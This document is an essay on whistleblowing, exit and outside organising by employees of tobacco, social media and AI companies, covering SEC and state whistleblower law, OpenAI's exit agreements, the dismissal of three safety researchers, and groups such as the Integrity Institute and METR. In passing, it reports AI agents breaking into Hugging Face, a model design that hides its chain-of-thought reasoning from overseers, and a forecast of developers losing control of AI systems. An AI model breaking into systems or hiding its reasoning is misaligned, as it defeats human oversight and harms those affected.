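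Haugen has a better claim to have prompted official action. The attorneys general opened their investigation of Instagram after the Wall Street Journal published stories based on her documents. Forty-four of them had already urged Facebook in May 2021 to drop a planned version of Instagram for children, so they might have investigated without her a year or two later. But they would have had less reason to expect that the company held damaging research.

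Béjar's case is different because investigators came to him. He told senators that a 2023 subpoena to testify about his emails to executives made him realise nothing had changed in the two years since he wrote them. The states could therefore have used his evidence even if he had never spoken publicly. His most important act came before he decided to disclose anything. He had sent executives specific figures in a dated email, so they could not later claim ignorance.

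An AI policy employee who would never leak can still write down which test a model failed, who decided to release it and what she recommended. The record may never matter, and managers may resent it, but it will be evidence if a court or regulator investigates.

Facebook's own staff played a smaller part in New Mexico's privacy case. Christopher Wylie, the whistleblower who brought the scandal to wide attention in 2018, had worked for Cambridge Analytica. The judge relied heavily on Zuckerberg's internal messages, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Ordered To Pay Record $25 Billion in Cambridge Analytica-Linked Case*. In one, he suggested giving users a chance to change their privacy settings "but obviously don't encourage it". In the children's case, the state drew much of its evidence from decoy accounts that investigators had set up to look as if they belonged to minors.

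### Years from warning to consequence

The table counts from the first clear internal warning to disclosure, and from disclosure to the first major legal consequence.

| Internal warning | Disclosure | Consequence | Years before disclosure | Years after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company lawyer calls nicotine addictive, July 1963 | May 1994 | Settlement, November 1998 | 30.8 | 4.5 | 35.3 |
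| Wigand's objections, by March 1993 | November 1995 | Settlement, November 1998 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| Facebook learns that Cambridge Analytica has users' data, December 2015 | March 2018 | $5 billion federal penalty, July 2019 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Zhang reports the Honduran network, August 2018 | September 2020 | None | 2.1 | – | – |
| Instagram research on teenage girls, March 2020 | September 2021 | Settlement, August 2026 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 6.4 |
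| Béjar's team proposes goals, November 2020 | November 2023 | Settlement, August 2026 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 5.8 |

These figures are rough. Counting from Béjar's email instead of his proposal gives 4.8 years, and counting to New Mexico's penalty gives 10.8 years for Cambridge Analytica. The cases are well known partly because they led to results, so a typical disclosure probably has a worse outcome.

An insider can shorten only the time before disclosure. If Haugen had gone to the newspapers on the day the research appeared, and everything afterwards had taken just as long, the settlement would have come in early 2025, five years after the warning.

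That was slow but still useful, because Instagram in 2026 had many of the features that the research had criticised years earlier. But a developer that replaces its main AI model every six months would go through six models in the three years that separated Wigand's deposition from the tobacco settlement, and a court would be ruling on one that nobody used any more. Anthropic would also take in about $200 billion over three years at its latest rate of revenue, so a penalty on the scale of Meta's might not deter it much.

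Evidence about how a company makes decisions stays relevant longer than evidence about a particular model. A test showing that one model helps with a cyberattack may be out of date within months, but a message showing that executives released the model after it failed the test will still matter several models later if the same people are in charge.

An insider with evidence of a danger that could arrive within months needs to reach somebody who can act within days. The argument over Anthropic's draft bill matters to whistleblowers because an official could act on an employee's evidence sooner with the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders than through the draft's court procedure.

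Acting fast is also risky because insiders make mistakes. Béjar had colleagues check his email to Zuckerberg before he sent it, but its figure for unwanted advances was still nearly twice the correct one. He had years to correct the figure before he testified in court. An AI employee asking a regulator to halt a release planned for next week wouldn't have that time, so she should hand over the test results along with her summary and say which numbers nobody has checked.

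## Legal protection for insiders who disclose

An employee who gives a regulator her company's test results may be breaking her contract, and no federal law protects her just because the results are alarming. Congress has mostly written whistleblower laws for particular industries or kinds of fraud, and it hasn't passed one for AI. Employees of AI companies have therefore had to rely on a law about deceiving investors, as Frances Haugen did when she complained to the SEC about Facebook.

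### Complaints to the SEC

A company misleads investors if it makes a false statement about a material fact, or a statement that is misleading because of what it omits. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important when deciding whether to buy or sell. These rules apply to private companies that sell shares to investment funds as well as to listed companies.

An employee reports to the SEC by completing a form describing what happened, who was involved and what evidence she has. She can stay anonymous if a lawyer files it for her. If she provides original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays her between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects. In 2023 the SEC awarded one person about $279 million, but most complaints earn nothing.

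Employers may not impede anyone from reporting a possible violation to the SEC, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The terms of a contract can be enough to break this rule. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company, paid $225,000 because its severance agreements made employees give up their right to a whistleblower award.

Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue for reinstatement and double back pay, but only if she reported to the SEC in writing before the retaliation. Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty Trust, complained to senior managers, and the company dismissed him before he had reported anything to the SEC. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the act didn't protect him. The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report fraud against shareholders internally,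 but mainly at listed companies. Anthropic's staff gained that protection when the company sold shares to the public in November 2026.

### Turning a public danger into a deception

If a developer releases a model that tests show gives effective help with biological weapons, an employee who wants to use securities law has to complain about a statement to investors that the release made false, rather than about the release itself. That statement could be a promise in the company's prospectus to hold back any model that fails those tests.

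Laws that protect insiders who report that a company deceived investors leave out a lot. A company that made no precise promise has probably deceived nobody, because courts treat phrases such as "we take safety seriously" as too vague to mislead. A company that warned investors its models might cause a catastrophe is in an even better position, since it told them the truth, even though the warning does not protect the people the catastrophe would kill.

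A danger to the public may also be too small to matter to shareholders. A 1 percent chance of paying $1 billion for an accident is an expected loss of $10 million, which is trivial for a company with Anthropic's revenue. The SEC could still decide that such a risk was material, because a scandal costs more than the damages. Even then, it could only punish the company for misleading investors and make it correct its statements, because the SEC has no power to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

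### What an employer can forbid

A confidentiality clause can lawfully stop an employee from giving trade secrets, such as a model's design, to a rival or a newspaper, but not from reporting a crime to the authorities. A 2016 federal law also protects her from trade secret claims if she discloses the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That law may not help her if she is worried about something dangerous but legal.

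A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even if it is true and reveals no secrets. Employers can often buy this silence in a severance deal, but they can't use the clause to stop employees from talking to regulators, and California doesn't let them use it to hide harassment, discrimination or other unlawful acts at work. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. It doesn't restrict what employees may report, but it can deny them a jury trial and keep the company's evidence out of public view. Congress has banned forced arbitration of retaliation claims under Sarbanes-Oxley, while appeals courts have allowed it for claims under Dodd-Frank.

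### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which also forbade them to mention that it existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. Within a week of the report, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares back and released most former employees from the non-disparagement terms.

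In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal acts, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* lists the four principles the letter asked AI companies to accept. Companies would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent organisations. They would also let staff criticise them publicly as long as trade secrets stayed protected, and would not punish people who disclosed confidential information about risks after other methods had failed.

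The fourth principle is the most demanding, because it would let an employee decide that the company's process had failed and then publish company secrets. A company could reasonably fear that an employee would do this over an ordinary disagreement. But without this or a similar rule, the company can delay an internal complaint until the model is on sale.

In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged reports to the government. OpenAI said that its policies protected employees' right to make such reports and that it had already changed its exit paperwork. It later published its policy on raising concerns. Also in July, an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that some of his company's severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said the company wouldn't enforce them against people raising safety concerns.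 These changes removed the worst contracts, but employees still depended on companies' voluntary promises.

### The rules in December 2026

| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or covered colleagues able to act | Court orders and legal fees, alongside other remedies |
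| New York's general whistleblower law, in force | Current and former employees, and some contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Managers and public bodies | Reinstatement, lost pay and possibly punitive damages |
| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others with work-related information | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, the authorities and in some cases the public | Interim relief and compensation under national law |
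| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed | Current and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law, a security lapse, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

SB 53 protects a narrow group of employees. It covers a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities, but may not cover a lobbyist or an engineer who comes across the same results. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reasonably believes she is reporting a breach of state or federal law, but it doesn't cover dangers that break no law.

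The largest developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that these developers must update the reporting employee monthly on the investigation and give officers and directors a quarterly summary. Monthly updates are of limited use to an employee worried about a release a week away.

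The burden of proof in a California court may help employees more. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The EU directive similarly makes the employer justify the dismissal. It also protects someone who goes public if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger, or if she reported to the authorities first and they failed to act in time. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects disclosure to a journalist. But the directive mainly helps people who work in the EU, and most staff of the leading developers work elsewhere.

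New York's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a danger even if it isn't illegal, although they must usually try to tell their employer before going to a public body. Illinois has a broadly similar law. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), these states and California also have frontier safety laws, which the proposed FRONTIER Act would turn into federal rules. If Congress pre-empted the safety duties in California's SB 53, as Anthropic's draft bill would have done, California employees might keep their right to report breaches of that law, but with few duties left for companies to breach.

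The federal bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would close several of these gaps. It covers dangers that break no law, and an employee needs only a reasonable belief that the company failed to respond appropriately. She would complain to the Labor Department, and if it didn't decide within 180 days, she could go to a federal court and ask for a jury. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration.

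Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill with support from both parties. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups endorsed it in a joint letter. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

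### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had recently posted publicly about their worries about AI. Balesni and Korbak had also worked on keeping the chain of thought readable. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and staff had used it to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

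A month earlier, The Information had reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak inquiry. Its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing Signal messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. This account comes from Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters.

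The three researchers deny sharing OpenAI's secrets with anyone outside the company. Balesni had written a proposal that companies should avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He said he had discussed it with a board member and an executive, had permission to talk to Greenblatt, and sent him a version without company secrets. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI brought in after the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was his job (Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). METR had hired Greenblatt to help with that investigation.

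Wang said OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and had failed to remove it when she asked, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

OpenAI answered on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It said it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' open letter described, and that it didn't want to argue over the details in public (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). A spokeswoman said Signal wasn't an approved channel, but its use wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access in itself.

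OpenAI had a legitimate secret to protect. Anthropic also told its employees not to share model architectures with METR staff, even though it had just agreed to let them work inside the company. Disappearing messages make a leak harder to rule out, though Korbak called them normal security practice in Silicon Valley. The dismissals could have been a response to the leak or to the researchers' public warnings, since they came soon after both. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the further breach was, whether all three committed it, or whether the inquiry found The Information's source.

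The law would give the researchers little protection for talking to METR and Greenblatt, which seems to be what OpenAI objected to. METR and Greenblatt are not regulators, law enforcement or managers, so neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would cover those conversations. The securities laws wouldn't help unless one of the three researchers had already written to the SEC, and none has publicly said they did. OpenAI was a private company, so the wider protection for internal reports at listed companies probably didn't apply.

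Balesni's conversations with the board member and the executive are his best basis for a claim under SB 53. He would need to show that he had reported a specific danger from OpenAI's activities, but a proposal about designs that the whole industry should avoid may have been too general. If he showed this and that the report contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove its reason for dismissing him, which it has not disclosed. Sayidali and colleagues complain that almost nobody could prove that an earlier disputed dismissal at OpenAI was retaliation. Shifting the burden of proof would help with that problem, but only in a case that reached that stage. By early December the press had reported no lawsuit from any of the three.

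In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi notes that the researchers' letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. This would be easy for the company and may help its current staff more than a lawsuit would. Developers are inviting evaluators into their offices, and employees need to know which subjects and channels are allowed before they speak to them.

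### A broken promise that breaks no law

A hypothetical AI developer promises on its website to give an outside evaluator 14 days to test every model before release. A governance researcher in its San Francisco office learns that the evaluator had only five days with the latest model, which passed the tests the evaluator had time to run.

She should first check where the promise appears. If it is in the safety framework that SB 53 requires a large developer to follow, the company has broken the law after all. But a developer can write a separate document to comply with the law, as Anthropic does, and make its more ambitious promises elsewhere. Suppose this promise appears only in a blog post.

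SB 53 would probably not protect her for reporting the short test. Her job may not make her a covered employee, and a test that ran nine days short is not in itself a specific and substantial danger. She would have a better case if the evaluator had found signs of a dangerous ability on the fifth day and run out of time to investigate. The federal bill would remove the doubt about whether her job is covered, but it would still require a danger. If she worked in New York, that state's law would require one too.

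She could also be protected if the company keeps telling people that every model gets 14 days. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and federal law forbids deceiving customers. California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reasonably believed that the company was breaking either rule and reported it to a manager or the authorities, even if she turned out to be wrong. If the company had repeated the promise to investors, she could also complain to the SEC, and should do so before the company can dismiss her.

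Whether the law protects her could therefore depend on her wording. She is probably making an ordinary policy argument if she writes to her manager that the company ought to keep its word, but probably making a protected report if she writes that a published statement is now false and may break state or federal law. She should get advice from her own lawyer before sending it, since the company's lawyers represent the company.

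Even a successful report might not get the evaluator more time. The company could correct the deception by changing "14 days" to "five days" on its website, and she would have no false statement to report about the next model.

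## Former employees who organise outside the company

An employee who has failed to persuade her company, and has no lawbreaking to report, can leave and work on the same problem elsewhere. She still owes the company confidentiality, and her knowledge of it starts to go out of date. What else she keeps from the job depends on how she leaves and what she does next.

| What she does | Inside knowledge | Access to the company | Credibility |
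|---|---|---|---|
| Goes silently | Keeps it but makes no public use of it | Keeps friends there and could return | Keeps her standing in the industry, gains none outside |
| Resigns in public | Can describe it in general terms | Loses most of it | High at first, because she gave up her pay |
| Advises a regulator | Turns it into questions for officials to ask | May see more than before, if officials can demand records | Suffers if she owns shares or hopes to go back |
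| Founds an organisation | Can renew it by recruiting later leavers | Depends on the company's cooperation | Depends partly on who pays |

Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then joined the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests some models before release. Former insiders in such jobs can compare several companies' models, but they can't campaign against any of them.

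### The Integrity Institute

The best-documented organisation of this kind in social media is the Integrity Institute, a think tank whose members do or have done integrity work. IDDP's *Navigating Data Integrity and Digital Policy* reports that Jeff Allen, a data scientist, left Facebook at the end of 2019 hoping to create an "open-source integrity team". Sahar Massachi, an engineer on Facebook's Civic Integrity team, left partly because he was disillusioned and partly because he couldn't stay on the team if he moved to Boston, according to Brandeis University's *A Kinder, Gentler Web* (2022). The two began planning in January 2021, held a retreat for recruits in July and incorporated the Institute in September. Massachi put a $50,000 fellowship towards the costs. The members were volunteers, and some still worked at Twitter and other platforms.

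The Integrity Institute offers free membership to anyone with about six months' experience of integrity work at a platform, but not to people who have only been consultants (*Membership*). Members join as individuals, not as representatives of their employers, and stay members if they change jobs. They also accept an oath and a confidentiality policy. These rules let a Meta employee share methods with a counterpart at a rival without committing Meta to anything, but they also make the Institute a poor place to take evidence of a cover-up.

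In February 2024 the Institute had 400 members, and it now claims to draw on more than 600 professionals from over 80 companies. These are its own figures, and it's unclear from them how many people do any work, since its membership page describes even someone who only comes to socialise as "a great member".

The Integrity Institute's *About Us* credits foundations and individual donors with letting it work "independent of tech corporate funding". But the Institute also offers commissioned research to corporate teams, and its board includes eBay and DoorDash employees. The claim could still be true if companies pay for very little, but anyone reading a commissioned report should check who paid for it. If platforms provided most of its money, the Institute might publish a lot about spam, which companies also dislike, and much less about growth targets. Foundations have less reason to protect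 the platforms, though they can lose interest in the subject.

### What the Institute added

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a daylong workshop that the Institute took part in. Eighteen people from seven major platforms and several research bodies discussed how to rank posts by something other than predicted clicks and comments.

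Short product tests help to explain why Facebook's integrity teams lost so many arguments. Platforms typically test a change for a week or two before launching it. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality rules, such as the one against clickbait. After a month these users were more active and saw about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, then recovered and rose within three months. A company relying on a two-week test could have rejected a safeguard that was good for its business.

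An integrity worker at one company would have found it hard to establish this pattern alone. Even so, the paper is cautious, saying that ranking changes can alter outcomes such as how often people report harassment but seldom have a measurable effect on well-being or polarisation. The participants also needed public evidence for what they wrote. Their professional body had strict confidentiality rules, but part of this evidence came from internal documents that Haugen had disclosed in breach of Facebook's own rules.

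The Institute most clearly influenced a rule in March 2024, when the European Commission published guidelines for the largest platforms and search engines on protecting elections. Allen's *European Commission Cites Integrity Institute in Its Elections Integrity Guidance* quotes the guidelines as recommending "existing best practices such as those documented" in the Institute's election programme. Katie Harbath, formerly of Facebook, led the programme with Glenn Ellingson, and more than 30 members contributed. Allen says the Commission found the programme without coordinating with the Institute.

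The guidelines don't bind platforms directly, but a platform that departs from them may have to defend its choice. The EU's Digital Services Act requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks to elections, and the guidelines indicate what the Commission would expect, according to DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?*. The Commission could probably have found similar advice elsewhere, because the practices came from the platforms themselves. But Meta and Twitter had been shrinking the teams that used them. By writing the practices down, former staff helped the Commission to expect them of companies that might otherwise have dropped them.

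It is much harder to show that the guidelines protected an election. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the country's presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated campaign on TikTok.

The evidence of influence on a product is weaker. In *A big announcement*, Massachi wrote that Pinterest was changing its design decisions "thanks in part to us". Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals* reported that Pinterest worked with the Institute and the University of California, Berkeley on a guide to ranking. But Massachi doesn't name a feature that changed, and Pinterest may have sought out the Institute because it already wanted to give non-engagement signals more weight when ranking posts.

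Much of the Institute's other work shows access more than influence. In 2024 its fellows published 20 reports and briefings, and 45 experts from its community commented on nine proposed rules, according to the Integrity Institute annual report. An international network of online safety regulators also admitted the Institute as an observer that year (GOSRN, 2024).

### The Center for Humane Technology

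Massachi said of his colleagues, "we're not advocates; we are scientists". The Center for Humane Technology, which Tristan Harris and other former technology workers founded in 2018, mainly tries to change public opinion. In 2013, while at Google, Harris circulated a presentation urging colleagues to respect users' attention. Google made him a design ethicist, but he concluded that he couldn't change enough from inside and left. He later testified to Congress and appeared in the 2020 Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*, which reached far more people than any paper on content ranking.

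In 2018 Apple and Google added tools that let people track and limit their phone use. Harris's campaigning probably helped, but two large investors had also pressed Apple that January about children's use of phones. Facebook adopted Harris's slogan, "time well spent", but that didn't mean it accepted his criticism. Zuckerberg said he wanted people's time on Facebook to be "time well spent" while promoting a ranking change that the company's own data scientists later found was rewarding outrage.

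Campaigners also tend to need simple demands, such as the return to chronological feeds that some critics of social media want. In an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, switching Facebook users to such a feed in 2020 raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70 percent, partly because the normal feed included quality filters. Public anger can give legislators a reason to act, but they then need someone who knows about details such as these filters.

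### Knowledge that goes out of date

Facebook complained that *The Social Dilemma* relied on people who had left the companies years earlier. The objection was reasonable, though self-serving, since few companies let current staff criticise them in a documentary. If half of a former employee's detailed knowledge goes out of date each year, only about 6 percent is still current after four years. Allen had left Facebook four years before the Commission published its guidelines.

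The Institute could still give useful advice because other members had left more recently or hadn't left. That is the main advantage of a professional body over a single disclosure. Haugen's documents stop in May 2021, but a regulator can ask the Institute's members about a product that launched last month, and they can answer within the limits of what they may reveal.

A professional body can also survive its founder's departure. Massachi left in 2024 to work on American elections, which he thought required methods outside the Institute's own. Allen set out a transition plan in *Important news from Integrity Institute*, and the Institute later appointed an interim director and then a new chief executive. The board has since announced that the new chief executive is leaving too (the Integrity Institute's *Annoucements*). This turnover suggests that the Institute is not very secure, even if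 it no longer depends on its founder.

Outside organising by former employees depends on the companies continuing to train people. Layoffs have sent integrity workers to regulators, charities and smaller firms, which spreads their knowledge. If the platforms don't replace them, there will eventually be fewer people with recent experience to consult.

A similar body for AI policy staff would have a more immediate problem recruiting members. After OpenAI's dispute with three safety researchers over their outside contacts, employees might hesitate to join a group that included their counterparts at Anthropic or Google.

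### Organisations founded by former AI staff

When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he explained that the company had increasingly restricted what he could publish and that people often dismissed warnings from industry as hype. OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models. Early access would help him learn more about the models, but he hesitated because accepting the offer "may compromise the reality and/or perception of independence", according to Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*.

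In January 2026 Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside audits of AI developers but doesn't carry them out. It started with about $7.5 million, including donations from current and former employees of AI companies. With researchers from other organisations, it proposed four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles the limited outside testing that developers already allow, and the highest would be strict enough to support a treaty between countries that don't trust each other. Legislators could copy the proposal, but it doesn't oblige any company to accept an audit.

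METR, which Beth Barnes started after working at OpenAI, tests models itself. OpenAI brought METR in after the Hugging Face attack, which shows how much access a former employee's organisation can get. But METR needs a company's permission to see its systems, and the company can withdraw that permission.

Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project needs less cooperation because it mainly makes forecasts. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (April 2025), describes month by month how a company might automate AI research and lose control of the resulting systems. The US vice president, JD Vance, said he had read it, which is unusual attention for a small non-profit, but no federal rule has clearly come from it. The forecast also relies less on secrets that go out of date. Readers can check its assumptions against published test results, though Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI probably persuaded many of them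 to read it.

### The resignations of 2026

At least four senior people left AI developers in one week of February 2026. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* presented the departures as a sign of ethical concern, but the evidence for that is uneven. Two of those who left were xAI co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, who posted friendly farewells. Elon Musk implied that he had pushed them out.

The other two did raise ethical objections. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic who planned to study poetry after leaving, published a two-page letter about a world "in peril" and constant pressure to "set aside what matters most". Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in the New York Times that she was resigning over advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing answers, but she predicted that its need for revenue would lead it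 to weaken those promises. Outsiders can check that prediction in a year or two. Sharma's letter was less specific, though he may have been unable to give details without breaking a confidence.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew much more attention. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC7 Los Angeles. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were racing because they trusted no one else to get there first, much as Shaya Zarkesh argued in his letter to former colleagues.

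Two senior colleagues who were staying at Anthropic then supported part of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at the company, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were the most concerned.

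A company can call a former employee bitter or badly informed, but it can hardly say that about the people running its safety research. Coxon's exit also gave them an occasion to speak, so in this case exit produced some voice instead of reducing it. But Hubinger and Marks confirmed the danger, which Anthropic's leaders also acknowledge, and that is very different from agreeing that Anthropic should stop or that its employees should leave. Their candour may even have protected the company from some criticism, since a firm that tolerates such statements looks honest while it continues to build AI.

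### Attention and decisions

OpenAI retreated from its exit agreements after Kokotajlo left and refused to sign. This is the clearest example of a decision that followed a departure from an AI developer, though it was a small one. The complaint concerned a specific clause that reporters could quote and the company had trouble defending, and removing it didn't delay any product. Jan Leike's public criticism may also have led OpenAI to create its safety committee sooner, but other people were pressing the company too.

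Hitzig asked for something more expensive, and OpenAI went ahead with advertising. Coxon's case is harder to interpret because Dario Amodei called for slower progress a few days later. Coxon may have affected the timing, but the Hugging Face attack and July's *Pacing the Frontier* statement were already pushing Amodei in that direction. Both companies had also paused some of their work before Coxon resigned. Early drafts of Amodei's essay, if any survive, would show whether the posts changed what he proposed.

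A resignation is more likely to change a decision if the person leaves before the company has committed itself and names the decision they want changed. Coxon objected to the whole race, so no single concession could have satisfied him. The same week he posted, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

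## Companies founded on a mission and companies with an inherited product

Jacob Coxon resigned from a company whose founders started it because they thought AI was dangerous, whereas no cigarette company was founded out of concern about smoking. Tobacco executives had inherited a product that people had been smoking for decades when epidemiologists linked it to lung cancer, and oil executives were in much the same position when they learned about global warming. Defenders of AI developers therefore object to comparing them with tobacco and oil companies. They say reformers in the older industries were asking their employers to give up their main product, while a reformer at Anthropic is asking the company to do what its founders intended.

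The objection combines five claims: the founders wanted to reduce a danger, the current leaders still believe in that mission, the company hires people who agree with them, its legal structure lets the leaders put the mission ahead of profit, and it can remove the harm from its product and keep selling the product. The last claim matters most, because if it is false, the leaders have to choose between their mission and their sales even if the other four are true.

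A founding motive can also count against a company. Founders who warn that a product is dangerous and then build it have chosen to do so, unlike the tobacco executives of 1950, who inherited theirs. Such founders therefore need a good reason to think the world is safer with them in business.

### The four industries compared

| | Tobacco | Oil | Social media | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
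| Founding motive | Profit | Profit | Profit and a public mission | Reducing a danger, at some companies (disputed) |
| What leaders say about the harm | Denied it for decades | Cast doubt on it, later accepted it | Admit some, dispute its extent | Several warn of catastrophe |
| Staff who joined to reduce harm | A few scientists | Mainly in low-carbon units | Integrity teams | Unusually many at Anthropic (disputed) |
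| Legal structure | Ordinary companies | Ordinary companies | Founders hold most votes at Meta and Google | A foundation or trust at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Can the company separate harm from product? | Not from cigarettes, largely from nicotine | Hardly | Partly (disputed) | Partly (disputed) |
| How certain is the harm? | Proven | Proven | Disputed | Everyday harms proven, catastrophe disputed |
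| How fast does it arrive? | Decades | Decades | Days to years | Days for misuse, unknown for catastrophe |
| Can customers switch to something safer? | Yes, to smokeless nicotine | Slowly | Yes, but their friends stay behind | Easily to a rival model, which may be no safer |

A social media company can separate some harms from its product more easily than others. Meta can lock teenagers out at midnight and still run Instagram, but a ranking system that spreads outrage may also be what keeps people scrolling. People disagree about how certain the harm is because experiments often find small average effects, which can hide larger effects on particular groups.

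AI developers began with different motives. Google and Meta sold advertising long before they trained chatbots. Anthropic's founders say they left OpenAI to build a company that put safety first, and they believed safety research required advanced models, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, thinks the company used a "veneer of safety" to market itself, and that it worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about ordinary errors. Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, when there was hardly anything to market, so the safety motive was probably real. Khlaaf's criticism about ordinary errors is harder to answer, because a company can pursue its mission faithfully and still neglect harms the mission doesn't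 mention.

Zarkesh agrees that Anthropic selects for altruistic employees. But people who think nobody should build such models seldom apply, so the company mostly gets staff who worry about the danger and also accept that building is the answer to it. Money also complicates their judgement. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that the share offering made hundreds of people millionaires. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, a recruit planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see his shares fall, but recognised that the shares might still distort his incentives. The newmoney article *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* reports that Anthropic warned investors that competition, senior departures or rapid growth could pull it away from its mission.

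Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can control and understand, and that avoiding disaster requires the same thing (Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025)). This is true of a model that might delete a customer's files, but less so of one that can find security flaws in a bank's software, where harm is harder to separate from the product because the same skill helps both the bank and its attackers. A developer can block dangerous requests, but doing so also blocks some honest users. In a reply that thezvi reprints, Amodei says biologists joke about how restrictive Anthropic's filters are, and competitors sometimes advertise looser ones.

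Harm is hardest to separate from the product when the product is AI that improves AI. thezvi interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that building such AI is the core of the company's business plan and that the company will lose to rivals if it fails. In September, Amodei gave AI improving AI as his first reason for slowing down.

People still dispute the risk of a catastrophe partly because it hasn't happened. Epidemiologists could count dead smokers, but a reformer who fears a future catastrophe can only point to warning signs, which her managers can interpret differently without denying any facts.

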